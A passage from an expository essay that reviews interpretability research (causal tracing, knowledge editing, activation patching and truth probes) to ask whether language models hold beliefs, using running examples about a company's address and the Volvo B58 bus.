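Lu and colleagues compared the right answer for each fact with a single wrong one. For "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", the wrong answer was "Milan", so a patch could do well by restoring only the information that the road is somewhere in America. In the clean run, the right answer's logit had to exceed the wrong answer's by at least 1, which made the right answer at least 2.7 times as probable. Fennick would fail this test with "London" as the wrong answer but would probably pass with "Milan", so passing doesn't show that the model was confident. Lu and colleagues acknowledge the limits of using one wrong answer and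 say that their results don't identify where the model stores knowledge.

### Confidence and the strength of a trace

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, come closest to asking how tracing depends on the model's confidence. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. Park and Jo compared two such models, LLaDA and Dream, with ordinary language models of similar size, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They found that all four had the same early site, in the early-to-middle MLP layers at the last subject token, but the effects were weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models.

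Confidence might have explained this, since they observed that localization tends to be sharper for high-confidence facts. To check, they divided each model's facts into three equal groups by the clean probability of the answer. The figures below give the peak share of the lost probability recovered by restoring the early site.

| Model | Least confident third | Middle third | Most confident third |
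|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72.6% | 65.4% | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.0% | 68.9% | 77.0% |
| LLaDA 8B | 17.7% | 16.7% | 31.0% |
| Dream 7B | 33.6% | 34.1% | 52.6% |

The most confident third of answers had the strongest effect in every model, and the site of the effect stayed the same. But the effect didn't increase steadily with confidence. In three of the four models, it was slightly weaker for the middle third than for the least confident third. That last group was low in confidence only relative to the others, and for Llama it included answers with probabilities of up to 0.60.

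Park and Jo then compared the models on facts with similar probabilities. The diffusion models still had weaker effects at every level, so confidence didn't explain the difference. The comparison also has the most useful figures for a case like Fennick. When the right answer had a probability between 0.1 and 0.2, restoring the early site recovered 71 percent of the loss in Llama and 84 percent in Qwen. For answers above 0.9, it recovered 86 and 93 percent. The lower groups contained only 36 and 53 facts. Park and Jo left out answers below 0.1 because dividing by such a small loss made the results unstable. They also traced only facts for which the right answer was the model's most probable answer.

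In ordinary language models, an improbable answer can depend on the early site almost as strongly as a confident one does. But these percentages measure recovered probability, and Patch A would score 100 percent. To find out whether the early site raises the probability of the right answer in particular or of a group of plausible answers, researchers would have to repeat the comparison for low-confidence facts and record what happens to the strongest rival.

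## Whether the traced site holds a fact, a rule of thumb or a guess

A model can give the right answer without remembering the fact. It might complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it learned where she was born, or just because her name looks Swedish. Early tracing studies accepted any right answer and so treated the two cases alike. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) separated them and found that causal tracing gives different results for each.

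### Sorting predictions with three tests

Saynova and colleagues first check that a prediction is the right kind of thing, such as a place after "was born in". This excludes function words such as "the" and "a". They call predictions that fail this check generic text.

Next, they reword the prompt. A prediction passes if it is among the three most probable tokens for at least five wordings. If it ranks that high for only one wording, they count it as a guess.

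Finally, they check whether a rule of thumb, or heuristic, could have produced the prediction. They ask the model where the person's name is common, replace the subject with a word such as "He" or "It", and look for the answer inside the subject's own name. If the same answer appears, the model may be relying on the name or the wording rather than on anything it learned about the subject. They also use Wikipedia page views to estimate whether the subject is well known enough for the model to have memorized the fact.

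| Group | How they chose the examples | Example from GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Generic text | Wikipedia sentences, cut off before an ordinary word | "Walker added an immense amount of material to the" – "book" |
| Guess | real but obscure subjects, with an answer that ranks high for one wording only | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" – "Russia" (the right answer is Berlin) |
| Heuristic | invented subjects, with an answer that ranks high for five or more wordings and fits one rule of thumb | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of" – "Japan" |
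| Exact recall | well-known subjects, with a right answer that ranks high for five or more wordings and fits no rule of thumb | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" – "Singapore" |

The three most probable tokens after "Fennick Ltd is based in" are "the", "London" and "Leeds". "The" fails the tests. "Leeds" has a probability of 0.12 but could still pass the rewording test, which is based on rank. It could hardly count as exact recall, though, because a small company gets few page views and "Leeds" may well be among the ten most probable tokens after "It is based in", which is enough to flag a heuristic. The tests are strict because Saynova and colleagues wanted clean examples of each group rather than a classification of every prediction, so the model may have memorized the address even if "Leeds" fails them.

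The exact-recall group also contains only correct answers. A model that had memorized Fennick's old London address would be recalling something too, but its answer wouldn't count because the address is out of date.

### Different traces for different groups

Saynova and colleagues traced 1,000 predictions from each group in GPT-2 XL and measured what share of the lost probability each restored state recovered. Only exact recall had the decisive peak in the middle MLP layers at the last subject token. Guesses depended significantly on the last token of the prompt in late layers, and less on the last subject token. Heuristic predictions had several peaks of similar size, at the subject tokens in early and middle layers and at the last token in late layers. Results for Llama 2 7B and 13B were broadly similar, but for guesses the effect was slightly larger at the last subject token than at the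 end of the prompt.

A nearly equal mix of exact recall, heuristics and guesses reproduced the classic pattern from Meng and colleagues, which peaks at the last subject token. Yet two thirds of the predictions came from groups that don't show this pattern on their own. Exact recall may dominate the average because its answers tend to be more probable.

The standard test set for tracing may mix recalled facts with heuristics and guesses. It contains 1,209 facts from Meng and colleagues' collection that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. According to Saynova and colleagues, 510 of these answers could have come from heuristics, and 365 concern subjects so obscure that the model is unlikely to have memorized the fact, with 172 answers in both groups. That leaves about 478 possible cases of exact recall. Some of those could be guesses, which can't be detected here because the collection has only one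 wording of each fact. In eight cases the prompt contains the word "not". For example, "The expertise of medical association is not in the field of" counts as correct when the model continues with "medicine".

The figure of 510 could be too high or too low, because the filters detect only whether a heuristic was available, not whether the model used it, and Saynova and colleagues found cases that the filters had missed. Even so, we cannot assume that a trace averaged over this collection describes how a model recalls facts.

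The results also change with probability inside each group, which is their most important caveat for a case like Fennick. The main traces used each group's most probable predictions. When Saynova and colleagues traced the least probable ones instead, the last token of the prompt had a larger effect. They suggest that their test of confidence may need improvement, or that models process probable and improbable answers differently. So a trace of "Leeds" that peaked in late layers wouldn't show that the model was guessing, because it might be recalling the address weakly.

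Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025) added a second method in the published version of *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*. They blocked the last token's attention to the subject in nine adjacent layers of GPT-2 XL at a time. This lowered the probability of the prediction by up to 80 percent for exact recall, 40 percent for guesses and 7 percent for generic text. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt lowered it by up to 50 percent for guesses. So these guesses draw on both the subject and the wording of the prompt instead of being random. A guess about Fennick could similarly draw on "Ltd".

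They also trained a small neural network to tell from a trace which of the four groups a prediction belonged to. It was right 72 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. It may still not be able to tell whether a model is guessing about Fennick, because it may have learned to recognize other differences between the groups. The heuristic examples have invented names, the exact-recall examples have famous ones, and the generic text comes from Wikipedia. The exact-recall examples for GPT-2 XL also cover only 191 separate facts.

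### Editing where tracing doesn't point

If a particular MLP layer holds a fact, changing that layer ought to be the best way to change the model's answer. In 2023, Hase and colleagues tested this with the 652 facts they had traced in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. They used ROME, an editing method from Meng and colleagues that alters one weight matrix in one MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. For example, an edit might make the model place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. They scored each edit as

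(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the false answer. A score of 1 means that the edit raised this probability as far as possible. They then compared the score with the tracing effect for the same fact at the same layer.

The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, where researchers usually apply ROME to this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent.

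Tracing may have had little left to explain in that comparison, since the average score was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every other layer tested except the last. Hase and colleagues also repeated the comparison with three more editing methods and four more goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the goal was to make the model give the right answer to a prompt with a noised subject, which is the input that tracing uses.

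This has two possible explanations. The first is that the traced site may not be a store in the ordinary sense. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could hold a given fact and some happen to, so an edit to one layer can override what the model has built up in others. The second is that tracing may find hidden states that carry information while the model processes a prompt, whereas editing finds weights that are convenient to change. Hase and colleagues favor the second explanation and still think that tracing helps show which hidden states carry information. Either way, a successful edit doesn't confirm what a trace seems to show.

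*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) later supported that conclusion with a study of truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. Earlier researchers had used probes to pick out 16 heads that seemed to encode truthfulness. With the earlier editing method, changing those heads made the model's answers more truthful, and changing 16 random heads usually didn't. Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best edit for each set of heads. The random heads now often did as well as the chosen ones, and both did about as well as edits across the whole model. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were just as effective. The study concerns a general tendency to answer truthfully, not a single fact, but anyone who edits one part of a network and gets "Leeds" should check whether editing a random part works too.

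On average, edits work best at roughly the site that tracing identifies. When Park and Jo edited facts in masked diffusion models in 2026, the edits worked best at the last subject token in the early-to-middle layers. These layers overlapped with the traced site but didn't match it exactly, and edits at the first subject token also worked well. This average overlap is compatible with the findings of Hase and colleagues, who compared tracing and editing fact by fact. A researcher who traced only the Fennick fact would learn little about where to edit it.

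### Patching through a dormant pathway

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) suggest how an edit can work in a layer that doesn't hold the fact. They studied patches that copy only one direction in a layer's activity, meaning one weighted combination of its numbers. Researchers usually find such a direction by adjusting those weights until the patch has the effect they want.

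Their simplest example is a network with three internal units that copies its input. When the input is x, the units have the values x, 0 and x. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals x, and the first unit has no effect on it. The second unit is dormant, meaning that it is always zero but would affect the output if something changed it.

Suppose the input is 1, so the units are (1, 0, 1). We patch in the sum of the first two units from another run, where the input was 5. The patch raises the sum from 1 to 5 by adding 2 to each of the two units, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. In every ordinary run only the third unit carries the input to the output, but the patch makes it look as if the first two do.

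Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 XL, using 40 pairs of facts. They could often change an answer, such as a landmark's location from "Paris" to "Rome", by patching a single direction in an MLP layer at the last subject token. The patch stopped working when they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the layer's output. Copying all of the layer's activity from the other prompt had almost no effect. If the layer had been supplying the landmark's location, copying all of its activity should have worked at least as well as patching one direction.

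They also proved that for every such patch, some ROME-style edit to the layer's weights produces the same output at the patched token. An edit can therefore activate a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact, which would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in almost any layer.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) treats such effects as facts about how networks spread information over many units, not as illusions. It also shows that the test Makelov and colleagues use can reject a genuine pathway. In the toy network, raising the third unit by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so part of the third unit's direction has no effect. If we remove that part before patching the third unit, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, although this unit does carry the number.

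That is a good objection to the test, but it doesn't explain why copying the whole layer failed in the experiment on facts. Wu and colleagues also dismiss some of the experimental evidence, mainly because patches to MLP layers changed at most 4.2 percent of the predictions on another task, which involved names. Both groups agree that patches will often work in this way. A researcher who searched for a direction that turns "London" into "Leeds" could find one even in a layer that has no information about Fennick. Causal tracing doesn't carry the same risk, because it restores whole states.

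### Components that favor several answers

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found in *Summing Up The Facts* that the right answer comes from several components whose contributions add up, not from one place as we have assumed so far. They examined how attention heads and MLP layers in Pythia-2.8b directly change the logits for prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of".

When the prompt is "The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads read mainly from the subject. They raise the logits of words connected with the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome", regardless of the rest of the prompt. When the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of", such a head still promotes "basketball". Other heads read mainly from "is in the country of" and promote many countries, almost regardless of the subject. A third group does both. MLP layers at the last token also promote many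 countries without favoring the right one. "Italy" gets the highest logit because it fits both the subject and the relation, so all of these components promote it.

This would explain why wrong answers of the right type so often rank high. Suppose that attention heads reading "Fennick" add 1.20 to the logit of "Leeds", while heads reading "is based in" add 2.00 to "Leeds" and 3.49 to "London". "London" then leads by 0.29, as it does in the Fennick distribution, even though everything the model has learned about this company favors Leeds. Causal tracing could easily miss the reason for London's lead, because noising the subject would barely change what the heads reading "is based in" add.

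Chughtai and colleagues used a small set of prompts they wrote themselves and required the right answer to be among the ten most probable tokens. Their early results suggest that the heads that read the request depend more on the subject in larger models.

### Two learned answers

A rival answer can also come from the training text, as it would if some websites gave Fennick's old London address. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, created such conflicts. They invented 1,000 people with two biographies each that gave different universities or employers, and another 1,000 people with only one biography. They trained four small models, including GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-4B, on these texts. They also trained a second copy of each model on the same texts with one biography from every conflicting pair removed.

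To follow each prediction as it developed, Pham and colleagues turned the hidden state after every layer into a next-token distribution, a technique called the logit lens. In GPT-2 XL, the distribution narrowed in both copies until layer 40 of 48. After that, it kept narrowing in the copy with consistent biographies but widened again in the copy with conflicting ones. The other three models behaved similarly. Pham and colleagues conclude that a model settles on an answer early and that the conflict affects it only in the last few layers. But the logit lens is less reliable in earlier layers, so the rival answer might already be present there in a form the technique can't detect.

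They then copied activity from the consistent model into the conflicted one to see whether its answer would change to the other biography's.

| What they copied | Answers changed, invented people | Answers changed, real-world facts |
|---|---|---|
| The most effective attention layer | 21–67% | 14–43% |
| 30 selected attention heads | 68–98% | 35–61% |

The selected heads came from several layers, so no single layer resolved the conflict. More than half of the heads that most strongly favored one answer also strongly favored the other, which fits additive recall. Pham and colleagues looked for a common set of heads that resolves conflicts in general but didn't find one. They think partly separate circuits retrieve the two answers, and the model outputs the one with the stronger signal.

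The study focused mostly on attention heads rather than MLP layers, so it doesn't show whether the site that causal tracing finds holds both answers. It does make late-layer effects harder to interpret, because if the decisive states for "Leeds" were near the end of the network, the model might be guessing among big cities or might have learned two addresses.

### What the accounts of belief can conclude

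All of these experiments used models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than today's leading systems, so their findings about layers and heads may not hold for larger models. The distinction between facts, rules of thumb and guesses should still matter, but each account of belief draws it differently.

For a dispositionalist, the rewording test that Saynova and colleagues use is more relevant than the traces, because it measures what the model tends to output. The origin of an answer doesn't decide whether the model believes it. A person who assumes that Hirashima Hideyoshi is Japanese only because of the name, says so and plans accordingly still believes it. A model that relied on a heuristic could also believe its answer if it drew the right inferences and acted on it. A guess that disappears under other wordings doesn't count as a belief on this account, even if its trace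 is strong.

The credal account can allow degrees of belief in all of these cases. A name is evidence of nationality, and "Ltd" is evidence of a British address, so a rule of thumb can support a reasonable credence. A credence of 0.43 in Leeds could come from a faint memory, from two conflicting memories or from general knowledge of British cities. Tracing might help distinguish these sources, but the size of a trace doesn't measure credence, since even an improbable answer can have a strong trace.

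This distinction matters most to representationalists. Exact recall is their best candidate for a stored belief, although the middle-layer peak doesn't show that the model uses the information for anything except completing the sentence. A heuristic answer looks more like a derived belief, so whether it counts as a belief depends on whether derived beliefs do. If a model has learned two addresses, a representationalist could say that it has two contradictory beliefs in separate stores, as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allow for people. But many attention heads promote both answers, which makes it harder to defend the claim that the stores are separate.

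Those who think the probabilities concern only text can accept all these results. On their view, what Saynova and colleagues call exact recall is a strong association between one subject and the next word, and a heuristic is an association that covers many subjects. The traces may show which kind of association produced "Leeds", but neither kind would be a belief about where Fennick is.

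## Whether probes find knowledge that the output does not show

Tracing studies examine the causes of an answer that the model gives. A model might also have information about an answer that it almost never gives, and some researchers use truth probes to look for that information. If what they find is knowledge, an answer's near-zero probability doesn't show that the model lacks a belief.

### How a truth probe works

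To train a truth probe, researchers collect statements, or questions paired with answers, that they can label true or false. They run each one through the language model and save a hidden state, usually the one for the last token. They then fit a small classifier to these states. The simplest kind computes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b to bring p close to 1 for true items and close to 0 for false ones. The language model itself doesn't change. Researchers often train a probe for every layer and keep the one that does best on examples they held back.

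For a new item, the probe returns a number between 0 and 1. Training penalized the probe, not the language model, for getting this number wrong, so it may not be the model's credence even though it looks like one. The probe also has to return a number for every item, so "Fennick Ltd is based in Leeds" would get a score even if the model had no information about the company. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that probes with only two labels can't mark a statement as neither true nor false.

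### Measuring knowledge by ranking answers

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked whether models have more factual knowledge than their output shows. They measured knowledge by how well a model ranks answers. For each question, they paired every correct answer with every plausible wrong one. K is the share of these pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if the ranking is perfect and 0 otherwise.

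K depends on how one scores the answers. External scoring uses only the model's output probabilities, while internal scoring can use its hidden states. Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge if an internal method gives a clearly higher average K than any external method. They tried three external methods:

- the probability of generating the answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities;
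- the same probability adjusted for length, by taking the nth root for an answer of n tokens;
- P(True), for which they show the model the question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and divide the probability of "correct" by the total for "correct" and "incorrect".

Their internal method was a linear probe on the hidden state for a question and a proposed answer.

The study tested chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. It left out questions about company headquarters because an answer can be right at several levels of detail. For example, "Leeds" and "England" are both correct for Fennick. For each question, the study collected the greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1, and a language model from another family judged which were correct. The samples did not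 include the reference answer for 64 percent of the questions, so the study added it.

The probe gave a higher average K than every external method for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its relative gain over the best external method averaged 40 percent (equivalent to K rising from 0.50 to 0.70), with 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama. P(True) was always the best external method, which means the models were better at judging answers than at producing them.

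In 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. The most surprising cases, 9 percent of the questions, are those in which the model never produced the reference answer but the probe ranked it above every wrong one. The figure is 7.2 percent under a stricter definition, which requires that no sample was correct in any wording, that the reference answer had a probability below 0.01, and that the probe's ranking was perfect.

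The Fennick model isn't a case of this kind. With a probability of 0.12, "Leeds" would begin about 120 of 1,000 samples.

Gekhman and colleagues also used the probe to choose among the sampled answers. The figures below are averages for the three models.

| How the answer is chosen | Correct |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Most probable sampled answer | 22.3% |
| Sampled answer with the highest probe score | 23.7% |
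| The same, with the reference answer added if missing | 32.0% |
| A correct answer whenever one was sampled | 44.3% |

The probe therefore found a correct answer in only a little over half the cases where one was available. Some of those correct samples may have been lucky guesses, but the probe is far from a general detector of truth.

### The Volvo B58

One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma's answers got these scores:

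| Answer | Correct | Generation probability | Adjusted for length | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
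| K | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Generation probability ranks "Volvo" above every wrong answer except "BMW" and ranks "Volvo Buses" above none, so K is 3/8. P(True) scores higher, but it ties "Volvo Buses" with "BMW Group", which doesn't count as a success. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, although the model never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

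The probe's perfect ranking of these six answers is limited evidence of hidden knowledge. All its scores are below one half, so a true/false cutoff at one half would label every answer false. It also scores "Volvo" only 0.015 above "BMW Group". A random ranking would put both correct answers on top one time in 15. The stronger evidence is the averages over many questions. Luck is unlikely to explain those, because the probe did better in all twelve comparisons.

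### Whether the probe supplies the answer

A probe learns from labeled examples, so some of the knowledge it shows could come from those labels. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on 2,000 questions that didn't appear in the test. They also removed overlaps that could have given an answer away, such as a person who appeared as a husband in one set and as the subject of a question in the other. The probe never saw a question about the Volvo B58 in training, so it can't have learned the manufacturer from its labels.

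They also trained the probe on wrong answers that the model had produced. With invented answers that the model would never give, a probe could succeed by detecting how likely each answer was. They took both the right answer and a wrong one from each question, because if right answers came from easy questions and wrong answers from hard ones, a probe might learn only whether the model knew the answer to a question. They used questions that the model answered correctly under greedy decoding, and sampled the wrong answers at a high temperature.

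These are good safeguards against memorized facts, but a probe could still learn general patterns, for example that the full name of a company's division is more often right than a short brand name. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found that when models wrote their own answers, a classifier that saw only ten features of the visible text predicted correctness on new material at least as well as probes did. Gekhman and colleagues compared their probe only with output probabilities and P(True), so we don't know how well such a classifier would have ranked the answers in their study.

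As another control, *Masked by Consensus* (2026) predicts one model's errors from a different model's hidden states. If this works as well as using the model's own hidden states, the probe may be detecting which questions are hard for any model.

### Truth or association

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something it has learned, not whether its answer is true. A model might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often occur together, and the same association would help it answer correctly that he studied there.

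To test this, they had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 factual prompts. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the next-token distribution changed. If the change was larger than the average for right answers, they counted the error as caused by an association with the subject. Llama made 1,406 errors of this kind and 7,381 others.

Methods for detecting errors, including probes, scored only 0.48 to 0.69 at telling Llama's errors caused by associations from right answers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They scored 0.86 to 0.93 on its other errors. The association errors were more common for well-known subjects. If the model had learned Fennick's old London address, a probe might therefore score "London" as highly as a true answer.

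The Volvo question is a partial counterexample, because "B58" suggests BMW, yet the probe gave "BMW" only 0.024. The two studies also differ in that Cheang and colleagues compare right and wrong answers to different questions, while Gekhman and colleagues compare answers to the same question. A probe could correctly rank the possible manufacturers of one bus even if its scores don't separate true from false answers across different questions.

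### Negation, typos and translation

Earlier probes often failed on kinds of sentences they were not trained on. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on simple statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and achieved high accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein report that when they added negated statements, such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent. It remained poor even when the probes were trained on some other negated sentences. A probe that tracked truth should have handled negation with little trouble.

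Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, reply that this was a failure of the trained probe. They trained new probes on each altered version of their statements and tested them on that same version. A non-linear probe did about as well on negated statements as on the originals, so the hidden states must still have separated true from false. However, Marks and Tegmark, whose work Herrmann and Levinstein discuss, found that models seem to encode the truth of affirmative and negative statements about cities along different directions. If each kind of sentence needs its own probe, it is harder to say that the model has one state that marks things as true.

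Other changes damaged the hidden states themselves. Haller and colleagues tested ten models from four families on statements altered by typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order or translation into French or Spanish. For Llama 3.1 8B, linear probes, non-linear probes and P(True) all scored at least 0.96 on the original simple statements. Scores generally fell as the wording became less like ordinary text. Larger models weren't clearly better, and the states of the 70-billion-parameter Llama were the least robust to these changes. The scores fell about as steeply on questions the model answered correctly in a standard test.

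Some of the drop in scores may come from difficulty reading the altered text. A person who knows who makes the B58 bus could fail to recognize the answer in a badly garbled sentence. This explains the drop after translation less well, because translation hardly changed the probability the model assigned to the text, though machine translation can also introduce mistakes. A probe that finds the right answer in one wording may have found something much narrower than a belief about who makes the bus.

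### Information that already reaches the output

Villuri and colleagues raise a different objection, that much of what probes find isn't hidden. They asked the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from given premises, and half of them did. The model answered yes every time, so it was right 50 percent of the time, but a probe on its hidden states scored 0.964 at separating valid conclusions from invalid ones.

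The model's own logits scored 0.887. "YES" always had a higher logit than "NO", but its lead tended to be larger when the conclusion was valid. Villuri and colleagues therefore counted an answer as yes only when the lead exceeded a threshold, which they chose using other logical structures. This raised accuracy to 81 percent. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage over the logits almost disappeared, with the probe scoring 0.989 and the logits 0.980.

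Sometimes the model held very little knowledge for a probe to find. In another task, the model judges a claim about where an ant ends up after a series of moves on a grid. On long paths, the logits scored 0.54 and the probe 0.58, which suggests that the model hadn't computed the answer.

These results are a strong reason not to infer hidden knowledge just because a probe beats a model's yes-or-no answers. They are weaker evidence against Gekhman and colleagues, because K depends only on the order of the scores. If the model is biased toward saying "correct", P(True) will be too high for every answer, but the order can stay the same. A shifted threshold therefore can't explain why the probe ranked answers better than P(True) did. Judging an argument from stated premises is also a different task from recalling a fact, such as which company makes a bus.

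We can't rule out that a better prompt would have closed the gap. The definition of hidden knowledge compares the probe with every possible external method, and no study can try them all.

### Recognizing an answer without recalling it

Recent studies suggest that language models, like people, often recognize answers that they can't recall, and that failures of recall cause many factual errors.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counts a fact as encoded if the model can supply the missing answer when given the passage where the fact originally appeared, and as known if the model can also answer four separate questions about it. Two of these questions are direct, such as where Oasis played its first gig, and two are reversed, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

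GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts. Without reasoning first, they failed to recall 26 to 34 percent of the facts, and with reasoning they still failed on 11 or 12 percent.

The definitions exaggerate the gap between what a model encodes and what it knows. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tests, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four. A model with an independent 90 percent chance of passing each test would count as encoding 99 percent of the facts but knowing only 66 percent.

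Still, chance wouldn't produce this pattern of failures. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5 percent of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5 percent of those from the most-visited. But it directly recalled 63.3 percent of the encoded facts from the least-visited pages and 84.6 percent of those from the most-visited. For most models, reversed questions were also harder than direct ones when the model had to produce the answer, but not when the questions were multiple choice. With reasoning, the models designed for it recovered 40 to 65 percent of the encoded facts they couldn't recall directly, compared with 5 to 20 percent of the facts they hadn't encoded.

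Calderon and colleagues suggest that knowledge that seems hidden inside a model may need the right context to appear in its output. For example, "Leeds" might have a much higher probability at the end of a paragraph about Fennick's history than after "Fennick Ltd is based in".

But a model can recognize an answer without believing it over its rivals. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an invented disease. The models learned to confirm each fact before they could state it. Further training on unrelated facts damaged their ability to state the original facts more than their ability to confirm them.

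They then trained the models on a new answer to the same question. The models stopped giving the old answer but still confirmed both it and the new one. A model trained this way on Fennick's move from London to Leeds might say "Leeds" and still agree that the company is in London. If we looked only at whether it recognized "London", we would credit it with a belief that its answer contradicts.

Larger commercial models had a milder version of the problem. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 were worse at rejecting a wrong song for a given place in the US charts if it had held that place a week earlier or later. Ranking rival answers, as Gekhman and colleagues do, is a better test of belief than asking a model to confirm them one at a time.

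### What would show that the model uses the information

Even a perfect ranking doesn't meet the use criterion, because the model's behavior may not depend on the state that the probe reads. In *Inside-Out*, the researchers, not the model, used the probe's scores to choose better answers.

In the Volvo case, the probe reads a hidden state that the model computes after someone has supplied the answer "Volvo Buses". The model has no such state when it answers the question unaided, because that answer isn't yet in the text. The probe's success is therefore evidence that the model can recognize the right answer, but it doesn't show that the model had the answer available and failed to say it. A probe that could pick out "Volvo Buses" from the hidden state at the end of the question would be much better evidence that it did.

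Researchers can test whether a model uses the information a probe finds by changing the model's internal state. Herrmann and Levinstein describe how Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true, altered the states that seemed to encode truth, and looked for a change in the probabilities of "True" and "False". For the Volvo B58, researchers could push the state for "Volvo Buses" toward falsity and see whether P(True) fell. A stronger test would ask the model where to order spare parts and check whether the same change made it choose a different company. Researchers would also need to try changes of the same size in random directions, since Wang and Veitch found that editing random parts of a model can work as well as editing the parts that probes identify.

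### Near-zero output and a perfect ranking

For a dispositionalist, whether the model believes that Volvo Buses makes the B58 depends on what else it does with that information. A model that never says "Volvo Buses" but picks it from a list, rejects BMW and orders parts from the right company has many of the dispositions that make up the belief. Gemma's P(True) scores suggest that it has fewer of them, since it would probably agree both that Volvo Buses makes the B58 and that BMW does. The probe's ranking counts toward the belief only if it predicts some further behavior.

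On the credal account, the model's credence in "Volvo Buses" could be about 0 (from generation), 0.980 (from P(True)) or 0.465 (from the probe). The probe's number is no more a credence than the others. Volvo Buses is part of Volvo, so nobody should be much more confident that Volvo Buses makes the B58 than that Volvo does, yet the probe gives "Volvo" only 0.080. At most, the probe's ranking shows that the model is more confident in one answer than another, and only if the probe measures confidence.

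Probe results could help representationalists most, because they allow that a model can believe something and be unable to produce it. The Volvo ranking could reflect such a belief, but it could also come from a model that has stored no belief about the B58 and can only recognize that an answer fits once it is given one. To choose between these explanations, representationalists need the tests of use, and they need the state to survive rewording better than those that Haller and colleagues examined.

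Someone who thinks the probabilities concern only text can say that the probe detects how well a question and an answer fit together in the training data. "Volvo B58" and "Volvo Buses" presumably appear together in articles about buses, so an internal state that tracked this would rank the answers correctly. This reply is harder to defend for a chat model than for a base model, because further training may have rewarded truthful answers. But when the texts are right about the bus, a ranking can't show whether the state tracks the truth or the fit with the training data. A question on which most texts repeat the same error would be more informative, provided the training data also included a reliable correction.

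## Whether the answer survives rewording, challenge and new evidence

The probabilities, traces and probe scores described so far mostly come from a single moment, before the model has learned anything new. We expect a belief to persist beyond that moment. Someone who believes that Fennick is in Leeds should still say so when the question is reworded, and should change their mind only for a good reason.

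### What one probability leaves out

Suppose someone tosses a coin with no idea how it is weighted, and treats every possible rate of heads as equally likely. After k heads in n tosses, the probability they should give to heads on the next toss is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The prediction is 0.5 both after one head in two tosses (2/4) and after twenty heads in forty (21/42). If the next toss lands heads, the first prediction rises to 3/5, or 0.60, but the second rises only to 22/43, or about 0.512.

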